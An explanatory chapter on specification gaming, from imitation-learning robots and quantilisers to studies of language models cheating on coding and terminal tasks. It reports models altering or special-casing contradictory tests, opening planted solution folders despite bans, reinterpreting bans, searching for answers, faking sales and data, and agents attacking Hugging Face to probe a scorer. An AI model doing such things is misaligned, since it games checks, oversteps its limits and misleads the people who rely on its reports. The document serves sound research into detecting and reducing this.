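The maintainers of the collection use strong search to find such errors, regularly having AI systems try to prove and disprove the statements. When they inspect the results by hand, they mostly find faulty statements rather than new mathematics. They also add simple facts that any correct definition should satisfy. If a system disproves an easy case that mathematicians know to be true, one of the definitions is probably wrong. These tests and other supporting results make up over a third of the collection.

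## Specification gaming with demonstrations and instructions

Agents can game goals, constraints and formulas because a strong search for high-scoring behaviour tends to find the flaws in them. A robot that only copies the assistant's recorded runs does no such search and has no task score to raise, so it has no reason to put a paperweight on the tray to fool the scale unless the assistant did so in those runs.

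### How an imitator can still go wrong

The recordings may already contain gaming. Suppose Alice has 200 recordings, and in 10 of them the assistant took a cup from a colleague's desk. A perfect imitator would also take a colleague's cup 5% of the time. Alice can make this worse by keeping only the recordings that end with coffee. If every theft led to coffee but half the honest attempts failed, she keeps 10 recordings of theft and 95 honest ones, and the share of thefts rises to 9.5%.

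An imitator can also learn the wrong cue. Recordings show what the assistant could see and what he did, but not what he was responding to. De Haan and colleagues identified the resulting error in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) and called it causal misidentification. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee in a kitchen where the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl. It then grasps the cup in every training run but misses once someone moves the bowl.

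The robot's last move can be misleading too, which *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the copycat problem. Suppose the assistant always waits ten steps for the lift and then gets in. After his first step of waiting, the rule "if you have just waited, wait again" correctly predicts nine of his next ten moves. But a robot that follows this rule never gets into the lift. In the recordings, the previous move was made by someone watching the doors, but the robot's previous move came from the rule itself.

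De Haan and colleagues trained policies for many possible sets of causes and then used trials in the environment to find the right set, though they tested this only in simplified settings. Researchers are still working on the problem. For example, *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked to teach the imitator which parts of an image matter.

These robots game the measure used in training, accuracy on the recordings, in the sense that they score well on it without doing what Alice wanted. But nothing steers their mistakes towards behaviour that passes her other tests, so she can find the problem by moving the bowl or sending the robot to the lift once.

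The risk is different if Alice uses the recordings to train a judge and then has the robot search for behaviour that the judge scores highly. The judge can also learn wrong cues. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study of three robot tasks in which rewards learned from people's preferences had this flaw even with large numbers of comparisons. A robot that only imitates is at risk when someone else has moved the bowl, but one that maximises the judge's score can be rewarded for moving the bowl itself.

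### Choosing among the better demonstrations

Alice may want the robot to do better than the average recording without letting it maximise a score. Jessica Taylor, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a compromise called a quantiliser. The abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the danger of maximising with a system that tries to win money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser limits this danger as follows:

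1. Start with a distribution D over runs that Alice trusts, such as the assistant's.
2. Rank the runs by their score.
3. Choose a run at random from the best fraction q, in proportion to its probability under D.

Restricting D to its best fraction q multiplies the probability of each remaining run by 1/q and reduces the rest to 0. No run becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If c(x) ≥ 0 is the harm that run x causes, then

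expected harm from the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under D.

Suppose the assistant's deliveries are equally likely to take any time between 10 and 20 minutes, and faster deliveries score higher. In the fastest 1 in 1,000 deliveries, he knocks a colleague over, which Alice would count as 50 units of harm if she had thought of it.

| Fraction q | Average delivery time (minutes) | Chance of knocking someone over | Expected harm |
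|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain imitation) | 15 | 0.1% | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 10.5 | 1% | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 10.05 | 10% | 5 |
| 0.001 | 10.005 | 100% | 50 |

With q = 0.1, the robot saves 4.5 of the possible 5 minutes. The expected harm is ten times the assistant's, the most the bound allows, because here the harmful runs are also the fastest. If collisions were unrelated to speed, the expected harm would stay at 0.05. Reducing q to 0.01 saves only another 27 seconds and multiplies the expected harm by ten again.

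The bound holds for every kind of harm, including those that Alice never thought of. Among all the methods with this guarantee, none achieves a higher expected score than the quantiliser. But the guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- **Harm is never negative.** If half the runs cause 10 units of harm and the other half prevent 10, the average is 0, but the best tenth by score might consist entirely of harmful runs.
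- **The demonstrations are safe enough on average.** If the assistant steals a cup in 5% of his runs, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 may do so in 50%.
- **The robot chooses whole runs.** If it instead picks from the best tenth of moves at each of ten steps, a particular run can become 10¹⁰ times as likely, so the bound is useless.
- **The harm does not depend on how the robot chooses or on what others do.** The assistant's occasional use of the goods lift bothers nobody, but a hundred robots that all prefer it could block deliveries.
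- **D is the distribution that Alice trusts.** If the robot samples from a learned imitation that does something the assistant never did in 1% of runs, and a judge happens to like those runs, the share can rise to 10%.

Some common training and sampling methods have similar bounds. If the robot draws ten runs from the imitator and keeps the one with the highest score, the expected harm rises by a factor of at most 10, because the harm from the chosen run cannot exceed the total from all ten. Reinforcement learning from human feedback penalizes moving away from the original model. If the penalty has weight β and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy makes no response more than e^(1/β) times as likely as before. This limit is about 7.4 for β = 0.5 but about 22,000 for β = 0.1, so a weak penalty gives very little protection.

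### Instructions that conflict with the tests

Language models first learn by imitating text. Most then go through reinforcement learning, often with rewards from automatic tests. When someone gives such a model an instruction, it may pursue a high score instead of what the person evidently meant.

An instruction to win at chess, for example, normally means winning by legal moves. Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) used a chess task to demonstrate specification gaming in reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) cite this result in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* but regard the chess task as a toy setting. More realistic evidence came from coding. A 2025 report by METR, an independent evaluator, found that OpenAI's o3 and other leading models cheated in increasingly sophisticated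 ways (cited in Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025, *ImpossibleBench*). In one case, a model tampered with the timing of its program to get a better score.

In experiments like these, someone has to judge whether a success was honest. Zhong and colleagues avoid this by changing the tests in existing coding tasks so that a program can pass only by violating the written description. If the task is to write a function that recognises prime numbers, a test might require the function to report that 7 is not prime. Some tasks have one wrong expected answer ("one-off"), and others have two tests that demand different answers to the same question ("conflicting"). The researchers tell the model that the description takes priority, so its pass rate measures how often it cheats.

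The study used 349 tasks from real software projects and 103 smaller ones that each require a single function. Under instructions tuned to discourage cheating, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off project tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the small one-off tasks.

The same study also compared four wordings of the instructions on the small conflicting tasks. All four forbade the model to change the tests. The loosest also asked it to pass all the tests, which made the instructions contradict themselves. The next wording left out that request, but GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time under both wordings. The strictest wording told the model to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description, and not to tailor its program to the tests. This reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, but o3's only to 33%.

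Stricter wording had much less effect on the larger project tasks, lowering GPT-5's cheating rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. Models normally received the failed tests and had to try again. Some cheated much less when they could instead end the run by flagging the task for a person. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. This suggests that GPT-5 could recognise most of the contradictions, and that much of its cheating was a response to repeated failure.

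Restricting access to the tests prevented cheating more reliably than telling the models not to cheat. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but the models then did worse on ordinary tasks. Letting them read the tests but not change them avoided this loss, though they could still write programs that handled the tested cases separately.

### Newer models and more explicit bans

Newer models still cheat on such tasks. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026), four of them each attempted 100 impossible tasks and cheated on 78–100%. Cheating rates depend so much on wording and setup that this result does not show whether models cheat more or less than they did in 2025.

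Roth and colleagues measure the effect of a ban more directly in their main experiment. They put the solution and the tests for each of 89 terminal tasks in a folder the model could open, and recorded every access. They varied a single sentence or short warning in the instructions. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model opened the files.

| Model | No warning | Avoid any unintended way of solving the task | Avoid exploiting an information leak | Don't access solutions or tests | Don't read this folder |
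|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

For four of the five models, more specific bans worked better, and an exact ban ended the behaviour completely or nearly so. A designer who knows exactly what to ban could usually remove the flaw instead. Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic, because designers rarely know the flaws in advance. Under that warning, the models still opened the files in 12–60% of runs. These rates are lower bounds on cheating, because the researchers detected only the use of files they had planted.

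The first column is harder to interpret. Roth and colleagues say a note in the folder indicates that models should not explore it, but the note's text, as printed, only explains what the files are for. A model without a warning could reasonably think it was free to read them. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the solution and offered to redo the task without it.

Even a precisely worded ban can be gamed. In one run, GLM-5.2 was told not to read a folder's contents but reasoned that it might still run the programs inside, an interpretation that fit the ban's wording but not its purpose.

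Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested bans in a wider range of tasks. In one, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. In another, a customer-service agent can improve its ratings by sending the feedback link only to friendly customers. Explicitly forbidding the specific trick lowered the rate of gaming for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. These bans almost eliminated invalid sales but had less effect on coding tasks with a wrong test. As in the earlier experiments, giving models an honest alternative could also help. In a data-entry task with a missing file, permission to skip that item reduced the rate of invented answers to below 3% for all models except Grok, which still invented answers 7% of the time.

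Models may also look for a shortcut when none exists. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave recent coding models 20 difficult tasks from three large software projects. Gui had removed the later versions that contained the answers and cut off internet access. Nearly every model searched for the answer anyway, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui chose tasks hard enough to provoke this searching, so the experiment does not measure how often it happens in ordinary work.

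Roth and colleagues also found more cheating on harder tasks, whereas Zhong and colleagues found more on easier ones. The difference may come from the kind of cheating. Reading a solution saves more effort on a hard task, but a model that has to make contradictory tests pass must first understand the program, which is easier on an easy task.

### Misreading, habit or aiming at the grader

There are at least three possible reasons why a model might cheat despite an instruction:

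- **Misreading.** It thinks the instruction permits what it is doing.
- **Habit.** It understands the instruction, but reinforcement learning has strengthened shortcuts that outweigh it.
- **Aiming at the grader.** It understands the instruction, but tries to do whatever it believes will earn a high score.

These explanations predict different results if researchers change one thing at a time.

| Test | Misreading | Habit | Aiming at the grader |
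|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model what the user wanted | It gives a wrong answer | It gives the right answer | It gives the right answer |
| State the ban more clearly | Cheating stops | Some cheating remains | Cheating stops if the model expects the grader to enforce the ban |
| Change only its beliefs about what the grader rewards | No change | Little change | Behaviour follows the new belief |

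The first test is the least reliable, because a model that optimizes for the grader's score may also give the answer it predicts will score highly.

Misreading probably explains much of the cheating under loose instructions. It fits GPT-5's fall from 92% to 1% and the steep declines in Roth and colleagues' table. It is a poor explanation for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which opened the folder in 16.3% of the runs where the instructions explicitly forbade it. The model sometimes rationalized using the solution as legitimate, which shows that misreading can occur together with a strong tendency to pursue the score.

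Gui favours habit, and argues that models learned to search for answers during training, in environments that accidentally contained them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and found that this training raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding tasks, which such training often focuses on, and 43% in other tasks. Some of the increase may reflect greater ability, since a few tasks were too complicated for the earlier models to game.

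The smallest increase was in a pair whose starting model had already been trained to imitate the written reasoning of two models trained with reinforcement learning. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues find this unsurprising. The result is consistent with the idea that a model can learn gaming by imitation, although one pair is weak evidence.

A comparison before and after training cannot separate habit from aiming at the grader, because reinforcement learning could produce either. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, designed an experiment that can:

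1. They wrote thousands of invented documents about a world in which the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained one copy of a model on these documents.
2. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies a coding task that forces a choice between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the work.
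4. They compared how often each copy broke the promise.

The documents describe both parties because a model that reads only about the grader might infer that the developer wants the same thing. The researchers used versions of o3 from early and late in a capabilities-focused stage of reinforcement learning, before any safety training.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
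|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% broke the promise | 24% broke the promise |
| Late | 87% broke the promise | 9% broke the promise |

Swapping the preferences roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by about 68 in the late version. A fixed habit of finishing no matter what would not produce such a large difference. The promise was the same in both conditions, so misunderstanding it would not produce the difference either.

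The same method gave similar results for choices with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its preferences changed little when the documents instead described a conflict between users and the company's leadership, or between either of them and an invented law. The increase was therefore specific to the grader, not just a greater tendency to believe the documents.

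This is strong evidence that models can learn to aim at the grader during reinforcement learning, but it covers only versions of o3 without safety training, on the tasks tested. The same researchers also examined an open model that others had deliberately trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. Training on particular cheats can therefore produce a more general tendency to aim at the grader, so the two explanations may describe different stages of the same process.

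Other evidence points the same way but is less conclusive. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes tests in which a model is told to give one kind of number but gets a hint that the grader rewards another. By the end of the same stage of training, o3 followed the hint more often than before, sometimes even after a clear statement that this would be wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the agents seem to have done so mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers.

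A model that tries to satisfy the grader may also misjudge what the grader rewards. OpenAI describes a test in which the model should refuse a dangerous instruction. The model may recognise that it is being tested but conclude that the test rewards obedience. Its behaviour then looks like ordinary instruction-following, although it complies to get a high score.

Bans may have a different effect during training. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* hypothesizes that forbidding cheating while the grader still rewards it would strongly increase a model's tendency to aim at the grader, because the model earns reward for disregarding what its developers want. Telling the model during training that cheating is allowed, a method called inoculation prompting, might slow this increase but not stop it, and could even speed it up if the model had not noticed the conflict between the ban and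 the reward. If the hypothesis is right, Alice should repair a faulty scale before using it to train the robot, because a rule against fooling the scale could make the problem worse.
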